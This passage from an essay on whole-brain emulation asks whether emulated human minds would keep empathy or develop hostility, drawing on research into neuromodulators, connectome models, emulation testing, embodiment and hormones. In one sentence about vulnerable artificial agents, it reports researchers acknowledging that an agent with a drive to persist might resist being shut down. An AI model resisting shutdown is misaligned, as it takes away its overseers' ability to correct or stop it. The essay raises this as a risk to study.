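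Nair and colleagues cite evidence that winning several fights makes a mouse more aggressive by causing lasting changes in synapses in the VMHvl. Vinograd and colleagues found that the aggressive state lasted longer in mice with stronger connections among the slow neurons. Their mice were genetically identical, so experience may have produced some of these differences. But a mouse that is more aggressive in general doesn't necessarily hate a particular rival, because hatred requires both a hostile reaction and a memory of whom it is directed at.

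Learned hostility can also weaken. Byrnes expects learned desires to disappear when they stop predicting reward. If the brothers met again and got on well, each pleasant meeting would raise the friend-or-enemy value. Avoiding an enemy can preserve hatred, perhaps partly because it leaves few chances to learn anything new.

### What a faithful copy would contain

A faithful copy of a human brain would contain all of these systems, including those that produce hostility. It would need the insula and cingulate, and the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are small, deep structures that someone interested mainly in intelligence might leave out. If Byrnes is right, an emulation with only the cortex might remember that its brother had cheated it and understand that its daughter was in pain, but have no innate drives to make it care about either.

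An emulation would also have its source person's particular loves and hatreds. A scan of dead tissue would miss passing moods, but grudges and loyalties stored in synapses could survive. An emulation started in a calm state might therefore become hostile the first time someone mentioned a brother the person had hated.

How long each hostile state lasted would also matter. Suppose that human anger has about the same time constant as the mouse's, and that a copying error doubled it from 100 to 200 seconds. Five minutes after an insult, the emulation would still have 22 per cent of its initial aggression, compared with 5 per cent for the source person. A second insult would then add to a higher level of remaining aggression. The emulation would recognise the same people and hold the same opinions, but it would calm down more slowly, and people who had known the original might notice only that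 it had become irritable.

The wiring alone might not determine this time constant. In Vinograd and colleagues' computer models, networks with the fast synapses that most brain models use could not maintain activity for as long as the real mice did. Adding slow chemical signals that acted over about 20 seconds gave realistic durations. The researchers suspect that these signals are neuropeptides such as oxytocin and vasopressin. An emulation that reproduced every connection but left out the slow chemistry could get angry and then calm down much faster than the person it was copied from.

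## What must be copied besides the wiring

Two brains with identical connections could differ in how long they stay angry, because slow chemical signals seem to help sustain aggression. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the easiest animal in which to study how much a wiring diagram leaves out, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had its connectome since 1986.

### Signals outside the synapses

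Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, used light to activate neurons one at a time in the heads of 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons responded, covering 23,427 pairs. They then used a computer model built from the connectome to predict the same responses. Pairs that the model expected to respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly, but overall its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. When the researchers adjusted the strengths of the model's existing synapses, and whether each one excited or inhibited, to best match the recordings, the fit improved but was still poor.

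Some of the missing influence travels outside synapses. Neurons release many signalling molecules from small packets called dense-core vesicles, often well away from any synapse. The molecules drift through the surrounding fluid until they meet a cell with a matching receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release these packets properly. Of the 1,314 pairs of neurons that had shown a reliable response in normal worms, 53 reliably showed none in the mutants.

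One of these pairs is the left and right AVD neurons. Three of the four worm connectomes show no connection between them, and the fourth shows a very weak one, yet activating the right AVD strongly excited the left. Many more pairs probably use drifting signals alongside ordinary synapses, but this test could not detect those pairs. The drifting signals also acted within seconds, although biologists had mostly thought of them as slow background influences. But these signals explain only part of the mismatch. The connectome model also predicted the mutants' responses badly, perhaps because a synapse's strength is hard to judge from its appearance.

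A drifting signal affects only cells that have a receptor for it, and an electron microscope shows the shapes of cells but not which receptors they carry. Fruit fly larvae have a small circuit that helps them decide how to react to touch. According to *Feeding state-dependent neuropeptidergic modulation of reciprocally interconnected inhibitory neurons biases sensorimotor decisions*, a hunger signal can influence the decision through one type of neuron in this circuit, which has the right receptor while its neighbours do not. The wiring diagram alone would not show which type that was.

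Other methods can reveal receptors. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until its synapses are visible under an ordinary microscope, and technicians can then stain it for particular proteins. They can currently label about 20 kinds of protein by staining the same tissue repeatedly. The brain uses hundreds of kinds of receptor, so the technicians would have to decide beforehand which mattered. If they left out the receptor for oxytocin, the modellers would have to guess which neurons respond to oxytocin and could not go back and check.

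Leaving out oxytocin and its close chemical relative vasopressin would be a serious mistake. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (2024), Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues disabled the receptors for both in the neurons that control aggression in adult mice. The neurons remained almost as active as before and still responded differently to males and females. But they lost the persistent activity that normally sustains an aggressive state, and the mice attacked less. Mountoufaris explains in Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain* that the mice still fought, but less vigorously, because they could not sustain their anger. If an emulation lacked the same signalling, an engineer who checked only how active each neuron was might find almost nothing wrong.

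Leaving the oxytocin receptor out of an emulation might weaken its attachments as well as its anger. Drug studies had suggested that prairie voles need the receptor to form lasting bonds with their mates. But Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, bred three lines of voles without the receptor and found that they formed attachments anyway. This may be because a brain that grows up without the receptor finds another way to form attachments, whereas a drug gives an adult brain no time to adapt. If so, an emulation would be more like the drugged voles, because its source person's brain would have grown up relying on oxytocin.

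The date of the scan could matter too. According to *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, female mice have a persistent state of sexual arousal that appears and disappears over days with the reproductive cycle. A scan captures the brain on one day, so unless the modellers also know how the chemistry changes from day to day, the emulation might stay at one point in a cycle that the living animal would complete within a week.

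### How much detail is enough

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) presents this sort of evidence as a dilemma for supporters of emulation. Emulation appeals to them because it seems to require no theory of the mind, since engineers copy the wiring and the psychology comes with it. That can work only if differences below the level of neurons and their connections make no psychological difference. But a sedative can calm an excited person within minutes, which is a psychological change, probably without altering a single connection.

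Supporters of emulation must therefore accept one of two claims. The first is that the mind depends on functions carried out below the level of the neuron. In that case they need much more data, in the worst case about every molecule, and have to understand much more of what the data mean, so emulation loses the shortcut that made it attractive. The second is that conscious feeling depends on the biological material itself, in which case no program would feel anything. Mandelbaum adds that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might, like a giant calculator, have no motives at all, kind or spiteful.

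The dilemma is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy only the wiring. But Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, including several between a wiring diagram and a map of every molecule. Besides the wiring, an emulation might need only a list of each neuron's receptors and a running estimate of how much of each neuromodulator is in the fluid around it, though nobody knows whether that would be enough. Mandelbaum's point about desire is less convincing, because a program that copied the mouse's aggressive state would attack whether or not it felt angry.

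However, large brains may tolerate a good deal of error. Almost every neuron in a worm has its own job, but a human brain spreads most jobs over thousands of similar cells, so random errors should largely cancel out. Suppose that 10,000 neurons together signal that someone is a friend, and that the emulation gets each neuron's response wrong by about 20 per cent, at random. The error in the average would be about 20/√10,000 = 0.2 per cent.

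Missing chemistry causes a different sort of error. If the modellers leave out a receptor that all 10,000 neurons share, and each neuron therefore responds 5 per cent too weakly, the average response is also 5 per cent too low, no matter how many neurons there are. Such a shared change can be powerful. A tenth of a milligram of LSD, most of which never reaches the brain, can alter perception for hours.

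### Frozen synapses

Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs from moment to moment. They know much less about the learning rules, especially over long periods. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes to hours, and form and disappear over days to weeks. Methods that show these changes in detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapse again a week later. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

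That is why most models leave out the learning rules and freeze the synapses in their starting state. A human emulation with frozen synapses could still recognise its source person's sister and remember their childhood. It could follow a sentence to the end, since the brain can hold a few things in mind through ongoing activity alone. It could wince at somebody's injury and, if the slow chemistry was right, get angry and stay angry for several minutes.

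An emulation that could not learn could not change its mind about anyone. A new colleague could be kind to it every day for a year and still be a stranger each morning. It would keep its source person's grudges, even against enemies who had since reformed. Its operators could mistreat it without making it bitter, although each episode might be just as unpleasant while it lasted.

Even people with severe amnesia can learn in ways that an emulation with frozen synapses could not. In the early 1990s the neurologists Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio studied a man known as Boswell, who could not learn to recognise anyone new. Over several days, one member of the research team was always pleasant to him and another was always unpleasant. Boswell remembered neither of them, but when the researchers showed him photographs and asked whom he would go to for a treat, he tended to choose the pleasant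 one. He had evidently learned whom to like without knowing why.

Anyone who wanted an emulation as a colleague or companion would have to switch learning on, and mistakes in the learning rules would then accumulate. The sceptical 2026 memo compares this to long-term drug use because drugs and small genetic differences can change how the brain learns. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines interfere with the formation of memories. Changing one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how people think. The memo also warns that faulty rules might push an emulation into states that no living brain could enter, for which medicine offers no guide.

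### Small chemical changes in living people

Medicine offers some guide to milder errors. Several known brain changes affect how people treat others. Some make people lose restraint and others make them stop caring, but neither is the same as wanting to cause harm.

In 1993 the geneticist Han Brunner and colleagues described a Dutch family in which a change to a single letter of DNA had disabled monoamine oxidase A (MAOA), an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline. All five affected men they tested had the mutation. The affected men had borderline intellectual disability, and their behaviour included arson, attempted rape and indecent exposure. They usually became aggressive when angry, often out of proportion to the provocation. This looks mainly like a loss of restraint. We can't meaningfully estimate how often the mutation leads to such behaviour, because the family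 came to the geneticists' attention through these problems and doctors know of very few other such families. The men had also lacked the enzyme since before birth, so their brains had developed differently, whereas an emulation of an ordinary adult would copy a brain that had developed with it.

Levetiracetam, a common epilepsy drug, has a milder effect. It binds to a protein on the packets of neurotransmitter inside synapses. According to the drug's US prescribing information, 13 per cent of adults taking it in trials developed behavioural symptoms such as irritability, anger or hostility, compared with 6 per cent of those taking a placebo. Among children the figures were 38 and 19 per cent. These figures also include anxiety and apathy, so they are not rates of aggression. Irritability is the best-known of these symptoms, and it often goes away when patients stop taking the drug. An emulation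 with a comparable error might snap at people it was still fond of.

Dopamine agonists, which treat Parkinson's disease by imitating dopamine, affect what people want. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients in 2010 and found problems with gambling, sex, shopping or binge eating in 17 per cent of those taking an agonist and 7 per cent of the others. These problems can take years to appear. When Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed about 400 patients, roughly half of those who had ever taken an agonist developed one within five years, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. A man who gambles away his family's savings does them great harm because he wants something else too much, not because he wants to hurt them.

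Loss of empathy is one of the defining symptoms of behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, which often damages the insula and the anterior cingulate early. Katya Rascovsky and colleagues reviewed 137 cases that pathologists had confirmed after death, and found an early loss of sympathy or empathy in about three-quarters. Patients may ignore a spouse's illness or make jokes at a funeral. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues found that 37 per cent of 171 patients had committed an offence during their illness, compared with 8 per cent of people with Alzheimer's disease. Common offences included theft, trespassing and urinating in public. Only 6 per cent of the patients had been violent, compared with 2 per cent of those with Alzheimer's. This behaviour reflects both indifference and lost restraint. Because it results from dying tissue rather than a small chemical error, it is a better guide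 to a badly botched copy than to a slightly faulty one.

Spite is not the typical result in any of these groups, which is somewhat reassuring. To act spitefully, a person has to recognise someone, remember disliking them, understand what would hurt them and accept some harm to themselves to do it. Damage is more likely to disrupt these abilities than to produce spite. But none of these studies was designed to measure spite, and a patient who acted spitefully in secret would probably have passed as normal. The studies also don't test the error that looks most dangerous under Byrnes's hypothesis, a small drop in how friendly other people seem, which would leave the abilities needed for spite intact.

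Most adults who take levetiracetam have no such symptoms, and about half of the patients on dopamine agonists in Corvol's study had developed no such problem after five years. A brain can therefore often cope with one small chemical change, but an emulation might have hundreds at once.

### Measuring the brain or understanding it

Some people think engineers could get all of these details right just by measuring neurons well enough. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote *The Age of Em* about a future society of emulations, argues that the brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly well separated from everything else going on inside it. He notes that artificial ears already work without copying most of the biology of real ones. In his view, once engineers can reproduce how each cell processes signals, they can reproduce the whole brain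 without learning how it produces pity or jealousy.

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes (2023) doubts that a brain could be emulated without first understanding how it works. In one example, oxytocin neurons in a breastfeeding mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone, which makes the milk flow. These cells were unusually easy to reach, and researchers knew exactly what they wanted to explain, but finding a model that worked still took about twenty years. In that model, the cells release oxytocin from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. A team that measured only each neuron's ordinary inputs and outputs would have missed this.

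People also come to dislike a new food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it. Some neurons in the insula seem to keep a chemical trace of an unfamiliar taste for three to eight hours. Anyone who studied those neurons for only ten minutes at a time would struggle to explain their behaviour. Nobody has shown that sympathy depends on traces like this, but if a quarrel at breakfast makes someone less patient at lunch, something must preserve its effect in the hours between.

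Byrnes mainly argues that knowing what groups of neurons do would help engineers if the first attempt fails. Without that knowledge, they can see that the emulation is behaving oddly but not what is missing. If they know that one group records who is a friend, they can check whether it still does so. They might also realise before the scan that they need to stain for a particular receptor.

These examples show that the measuring route would be slow, but not that it must fail. Hanson allows up to a thousand years for it. Byrnes points out that the researcher davidad, who has worked on emulating the worm and knows its difficulties, is still hopeful about a large project to upload humans. Sandberg and others debate that plan in the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* Both camps want a human connectome first, so they don't have to settle their disagreement yet.

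Byrnes would prefer to be wrong, because people who understood how an emulation of a kind and clever person worked could start changing its drives. Without that understanding, they could do little except run it.

### The uploaded fly

Even a complete list of what to copy would be of little use if nobody could tell whether the copying had worked. In early March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandy arena, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and then eating from a slice of banana, while lights flickered in a picture of a fly's brain. A couple of days later, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The posts drew millions of views.

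According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team joined existing models of a fly's brain and body, which exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. A network of about 140,000 highly simplified neurons, wired according to a real fly's connectome, then calculates the brain's response. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and the software translates the activity of a handful of them into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn".

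Separate controllers, rather than the brain model, work out how to move the legs. Their developers had already trained them to imitate real flies. Eon's team compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and it calls the visual system's activity "somewhat decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. A real fly reacts differently to sugar when it has just eaten, but the simulated one mostly could not.

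Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* is a critique from a group that promotes brain emulation and worries about the field's reputation. It points out that a body model that can already walk will turn almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, into something that looks like walking. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each step. The foundation's standard for an emulation is correspondence, meaning that the model's neurons should fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is not doing anything in particular.

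Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded much of this in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. He said the system was not a full copy of a fly and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

### The digital sphinx

The sphinx in that headline was another virtual animal, a fly's body with a worm's brain, which Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) described in *The digital sphinx*. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They left the worm's synapses unchanged, but placed an artificial neural network between its motor neurons and the fly's six legs, and trained that network by trial and error until the legs moved like a real fly's.

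The result walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total, so the worm's brain cannot have contained any knowledge of how flies walk. The trained network had learned to produce the walking. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can behave like an animal without resembling it biologically.

Reviewers at the journal eLife pointed out weaknesses in the experiment. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's brain, but they did not try one. Worms wriggle rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. Less repetitive behaviour could be harder to produce with the wrong brain model. One reviewer also asked how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if they had not built it to be meaningless. These criticisms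 are fair, but a single case is enough to show that lifelike walking does not prove that a brain model is right.

The same could happen with kindness. Suppose a company's human emulation is missing some of the brain's emotional chemistry, and the company puts a trained network between the emulated brain and its voice so that it talks like the source person. When a friend's father dies, the emulation would say the right things, but the words might come entirely from the trained network, and the emulated brain might not care how the friend felt.

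### Testing an emulation's character

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), Charl Linssen and Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation propose better tests of both the emulated network and the emulated person. For the network, engineers would compare how often neurons fire, how regularly, and how closely they fire together. These comparisons can expose errors that don't come from the scan. For example, if the computer updates the neurons in time steps that are too long, they can start to fire in unison when they shouldn't.

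The tests of the person would cover memory, language, planning, movement, perception, social understanding and helpfulness towards others. Many of these tests already exist, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how quickly people adapt when a rule changes without warning. An examiner could add questions about private memories. The emulation should match the original, not get a high score, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic, and a generous emulation of a selfish person would fail.

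Linssen and Koene call even a thorough set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient", partly because nobody has agreed on which tests to use or how close a match is close enough. Ordinary cognitive tests can also miss a loss of empathy. People with frontotemporal dementia can do well on them early in the illness, and their families usually notice the change from how the person behaves at home.

The learning rules are the hardest part to test, because errors in them take time to show. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an emulation gives each person it knows a friend-or-enemy value v between −1 and +1, and adjusts it slightly after every encounter:

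after a good encounter, v rises by a(1 − v)

after a bad encounter, v falls by b(1 + v)

The numbers a and b set how much the emulation learns from good and bad encounters, respectively. Suppose both were 0.001 for the source person, and one colleague was pleasant in seven encounters out of ten. The value would settle at an average of +0.4, so the two would be on friendly terms. Now suppose the modellers mistakenly set b to 0.003, so the emulation learns three times too much from bad encounters. It starts with the correct value of +0.4 and meets the same colleague ten times a day.

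| Time since the start | Average value, correct rule | Average value, faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| One day | +0.40 | +0.39 |
| One week | +0.40 | +0.34 |
| Three months | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| One year | +0.40 | −0.12 |

An examiner on the first day would find two nearly identical personalities. After a week, the difference would still be hard to tell from an ordinary bad mood. After about three months, the emulation would have stopped caring how the colleague was, and later it would begin to enjoy the colleague's setbacks, even though the colleague had not changed. Human learning is more complicated than this, but the patients who took dopamine agonists for years before they began to gamble show that real changes can be just as slow.

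Testing the emulation again a year later would not settle the matter either. Linssen and Koene expect people's personalities, needs and goals to change simply because they no longer have their bodies, so they suggest holding the first tests immediately after the upload. Early tests mostly pick up the effects of copying, but they miss errors that appear slowly. Later tests can detect these errors but cannot separate them from the effects of a strange new life. The scan has destroyed the source person's brain, so nobody can find out how the original would have changed over the same year.

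Engineers could partly get around this by testing learning directly. Before the scan, the source person could play many rounds of a money game with partners who begin to cheat and later reform. The emulation could play the same games, and the engineers could compare how quickly each turned against the cheats and later forgave them. That would catch a gross error, though perhaps not one as small as the error in the table. For slower changes, engineers could compare groups of emulated mice with living mice of the same strain over several months to see whether the emulated ones became more aggressive. Nobody has a mouse connectome yet, so that experiment is a long way off.

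## What the body and its hormones contribute

An emulation could contain every relevant synapse and receptor and still have no heart to race or stomach to turn. Some people think such a mind would lose its capacity for love. They see love and care as belonging to living bodies, which get hurt, need help and die, and they expect a mind with none of these vulnerabilities to stop caring about people who have them.

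### Why a vulnerable body might matter

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators have developed this idea furthest. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, start from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps body states such as temperature and blood sugar within the range that allows survival. They describe feelings as the mental expression of how that regulation is going. On this view, a machine with nothing to regulate can pursue only other people's goals. Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft materials that can be damaged, so that the robots would have to look after themselves.

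In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues object that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and responding suitably, which a human sociopath can also learn to do. They propose making machines vulnerable. Damasio, a member of the group, explains in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic machine would have to plan as if harm to others were happening to itself.

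In a newer version of the argument, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to derive care from vulnerability step by step. They imagine an agent that can die and whose sensors, limbs and decision-making can all wear out. To survive for long, it has to keep many possible futures open. Other agents can open up more futures or close them off, so keeping them healthy often helps the agent survive. The agent also can't draw a sharp line between itself and a partner it relies on, and may come to look after the partner as it looks after itself.

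This gives the agent a reason to help those it needs, but much less reason to sit with a dying stranger, and sometimes it would favour getting rid of a rival. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that hostile strategies often backfire in the long run, which is true, but there are plenty of exceptions. They also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down.

A simulation that they cite shows that vulnerability isn't enough by itself. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, modelled two agents that needed food, only one of which could reach it. At each step this agent could eat or pass food to its partner. The partner's energy fell at random, and if either agent went hungry for ten steps, the run ended. The agent with the food learned by trial and error, and its reward was the reduction in a quantity called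 drive, which measures how far the body is from its healthy state:

drive = own need + w × partner's need

If hunger counts as a need of 1 and fullness as 0, feeding a hungry partner earns the agent nothing when w is zero and 0.5 when w is 0.5. When w was zero, the agent rarely passed any food, even if it could see that its partner was starving. When w was 0.5, it kept both of them fed, and if it could also see the partner's state, it passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

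Yoshida and Man built concern into the agent by choosing w, so its helpfulness isn't surprising. The other agents' failure to help is more informative, because they had bodies to maintain and could perceive another's need. If w were negative, which Yoshida and Man did not test, the agent would gain from its partner's hunger, much as a person does in Byrnes's hypothesis when the friend-or-enemy value drops below zero.

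An emulation also differs from the robots these researchers have in mind, which are built from scratch and would have nothing to care about without a body. An emulation starts with human innate drives and a lifetime of attachments, so it already has reasons to care, but it may still need a body to supply the signals on which those drives depend.

In an online exchange with Byrnes, a commenter argued that love and family are inseparable from the biological body. Byrnes replied that people who have been quadriplegic all their lives can love, and that he expected such a person to go on loving if their brain were replaced with a perfect emulation that had similar inputs and outputs. The commenter answered that a fragile creature has good reason to show love because it motivates others to look after the creature, while a digital copy might be more interested in switching to another body. The commenter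 also said that a person on a permanent drip of cocaine would have different values despite having the same brain. Byrnes objected that cocaine works by changing the brain. He compared the commenter's argument to denying that torque comes from a car's engine because the engine would produce less of it in the ocean. The commenter accepted the comparison and said that nobody should expect an engine in the ocean to produce its usual torque.

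The commenter's first point rests on a confusion between why love evolved and what makes a particular person love now. Couples who know they cannot have children still want each other. The second point is better, because Byrnes specified similar inputs and the copying argument also depends on them, so his example doesn't show what happens when the inputs change a great deal. Psychologists have measured empathy in some patients who have lost part of their bodily input.

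### People who feel less of their bodies

The spinal cord carries most of the feeling from below the neck. *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues, 2019) compared 20 people with spinal injuries, 18 of them in the neck, with 20 uninjured people of similar age and education. They viewed photographs of people in pleasant, neutral and distressing scenes, and rated how strongly they felt for the person and how much the picture stirred them. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected blunted responses from the injured group. On a questionnaire, the injured group scored about the same for empathic concern and higher for perspective-taking (24.6 against 21.2).

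*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for 15 people with complete injuries at chest level. On the same questionnaire, the injured people scored lower than 15 uninjured people for perspective-taking (16.4 against 20.6) and empathic concern (16.7 against 20.4). They also took longer to classify a picture of a needle touching a hand as painful. All 15 injured people had chronic pain, and those who had found it most unpleasant over the long term tended to have the least empathic concern.

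Most of Guadagni and colleagues' patients had injuries higher up, which usually affect more of the body, yet they seemed to feel as much for others as anyone else. Pain is therefore a likelier explanation than missing sensation for the other group's low scores. The comparison is rough, because 13 of the 20 patients in the earlier study had incomplete injuries and kept some feeling. Patients in that study also responded less to pleasant pictures the more time had passed since their injury (a rank correlation of −0.67), which is worrying for an emulation that would run for years. However, the study did not follow anyone over time, so the patients with older injuries may have differed in other ways.

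Spinal injuries may also affect how people experience their own emotions. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses a study in which people with complete injuries read facial expressions normally but had trouble judging their own reactions to frightening and infuriating scenes. Other studies of such patients have found no clear change.

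In primary autonomic failure, the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating stop working properly, so a fright makes the heart pound less than it used to. Chauhan, Mathias and Critchley (2008), in *Autonomic contributions to empathy*, gave an emotional-empathy questionnaire to 15 patients with this condition. The patients scored lower than both younger and older healthy people, and age, sex, mood and disability did not explain the difference.

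But these patients seem to behave much as other people do. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) reports tests of people with pure autonomic failure, one form of the condition. They recognised facial expressions, worked out what others were thinking and made risky decisions as well as healthy people did, and did worse only on a test of attributing emotions. People with psychopathy also have weak bodily responses, and some researchers have suspected that these cause their antisocial behaviour. However, autonomic failure weakens the responses without producing the behaviour, at least when it begins in middle age.

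People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, are conscious but can move little except their eyes. They generally keep their sense of touch and pain, so studying them tells us more about losing the use of a body than about losing its signals. In *Impaired Conscious Recognition of Negative Facial Expressions in Patients with Locked-in Syndrome*, Pistoia, Conson and colleagues found that these patients were worse than healthy people at recognising negative expressions. Pistoia and colleagues think people read faces partly by imitating them. However, people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions normally, according to *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, so there must be another way to recognise them.

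Locked-in patients appear to keep their attachments to other people. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 of them in which 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships and 72 per cent said they were happy, though 58 per cent did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The survey included only patients able and willing to answer, and it didn't measure empathy. But patients who had stopped caring about their families would probably not have said they were satisfied with their relationships.

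People with congenital insensitivity to pain, who are born unable to feel it, provide the most direct test of whether people can share a feeling they have never had. The French neurologist Nicolas Danziger studied people with the condition in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). They rated written descriptions of painful events much as other people did and recognized pain in faces about as well. But when they watched videos of injuries in which nobody winced or cried out, they gave lower pain ratings and were less upset.

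Danziger later scanned 13 of these patients and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that the insula and cingulate responded in both groups. The patients may have drawn on grief or rejection, which hurt without physical injury. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Danziger says their empathy is "far from automatic." Patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline areas that people use for perspective-taking. Danziger's team did not find this relationship in the other group.

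An emulation that could not feel pain might therefore respond normally to someone who was crying but overlook someone who was hurt and quiet. Its source person's memories of pain would help. Most of the patients with spinal injuries, autonomic failure or locked-in syndrome also had decades of ordinary bodily experience, so they are a good model for the emulation of an adult but a poor one for a mind that had never had a body.

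No patient has lost everything a bodiless emulation would lose. All these patients kept their hormones and blood supply, and many kept the vagus nerve, which connects the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord.

### The signals a simulated body would supply

A body influences the brain through nerves and through the blood. The table gives the main routes.

| Signal | Where it enters the brain |
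|---|---|
| Heartbeat and blood pressure | The vagus and a neighbouring nerve carry it to the brainstem, which passes it on to the hypothalamus and insula |
| Breathing | The vagus carries signals from the lungs, airflow stimulates nerve cells in the nose, and brainstem cells detect carbon dioxide |
| Pain | The spinal cord, or a facial nerve, carries it to the brainstem and thalamus, and then on to the insula, cingulate and touch areas |
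| Touch | Fast fibres lead through the thalamus to the touch areas, and slow fibres that respond to stroking lead mainly to the insula |
| Hunger | Hormones from the stomach and fat act on the hypothalamus, and the vagus carries signals from the stomach |
| Stress hormones | Cortisol passes from the blood into the brain and acts widely, including on the hippocampus and amygdala |
| Sex hormones | Testosterone and oestrogen pass from the blood into the brain and act especially on the hypothalamus and amygdala |

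The brain must also be able to change these signals. When someone is frightened, the brainstem speeds up the heart, and the faster heartbeat then affects the brain. A recorded heartbeat would not speed up in response to the brain. Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) suggest some simple ways to make a simulated body responsive, such as an energy store that runs down with activity and sensors that become less precise as it empties.

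Some of these signals may need less detail than others. Rütgen and colleagues' sham painkiller lowered empathy, but in a later experiment, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, a sham gel reduced pain in only the right hands of 45 people, and they felt as much empathy for people with injured right hands as for people with injured left hands. If that result holds up, an emulation could share others' pain without an exact map of where its own body hurts.

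The rhythm of breathing helps determine how long a frightened mouse stays frozen, but not whether it freezes, according to *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*. An emulation with the wrong breathing rhythm might become afraid at the right moments but recover too quickly or too slowly. Nobody has tested whether breathing affects anger in the same way.

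### What oxytocin and testosterone do to people

The brain makes its own oxytocin, so an accurate brain model would supply most of the oxytocin it needs. Testosterone comes mainly from the testes, ovaries and adrenal glands, so a simulated body would have to provide it. The evidence doesn't really support either hormone's reputation.

Oxytocin became known as the trust hormone in 2005, when Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men play a money game after a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo. Of the 29 men given oxytocin, 13 trusted a stranger with all their money in the game, compared with 6 of the 29 given the placebo. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 677 men and found no overall effect. In 2016 a Belgian laboratory had reviewed its own published and unpublished oxytocin studies and found no reliable effect across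 them either.

In 2010 René Hurlemann and colleagues gave oxytocin to half of a group of 48 men and a placebo to the other half. The oxytocin group reported stronger feelings for people in photographs but were no better at identifying what those people felt. The same year, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made men more generous to their own group and readier to act against a rival group that threatened it. Both studies' samples were small compared with the failed replication's, and nobody is sure how much oxytocin from a nasal spray reaches the brain. These findings don't justify giving an emulation extra oxytocin to make it kinder, and De Dreu's result suggests that the extra kindness might extend only to its own group.

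An early result on testosterone also failed to replicate. A 2011 experiment found that one dose made 16 women worse at reading emotions from people's eyes, but Amos Nadler and colleagues found no such effect when they tested 643 men in 2019. A 2020 meta-analysis by Shawn Geniole and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.05 between people's usual testosterone level and their aggression, and no significant increase in aggression when people were given testosterone.

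Testosterone may have more to do with status. In 2016 Jean-Claude Dreher and colleagues gave 40 young men either testosterone or a placebo. The men then received offers of money from another player and could pay to punish or reward that player. Those on testosterone punished unfair offers more, but also rewarded large offers more generously. Paying to punish is a form of spite, so too much simulated testosterone might make an emulation touchier about insults, but would be unlikely to make it hate people in general.

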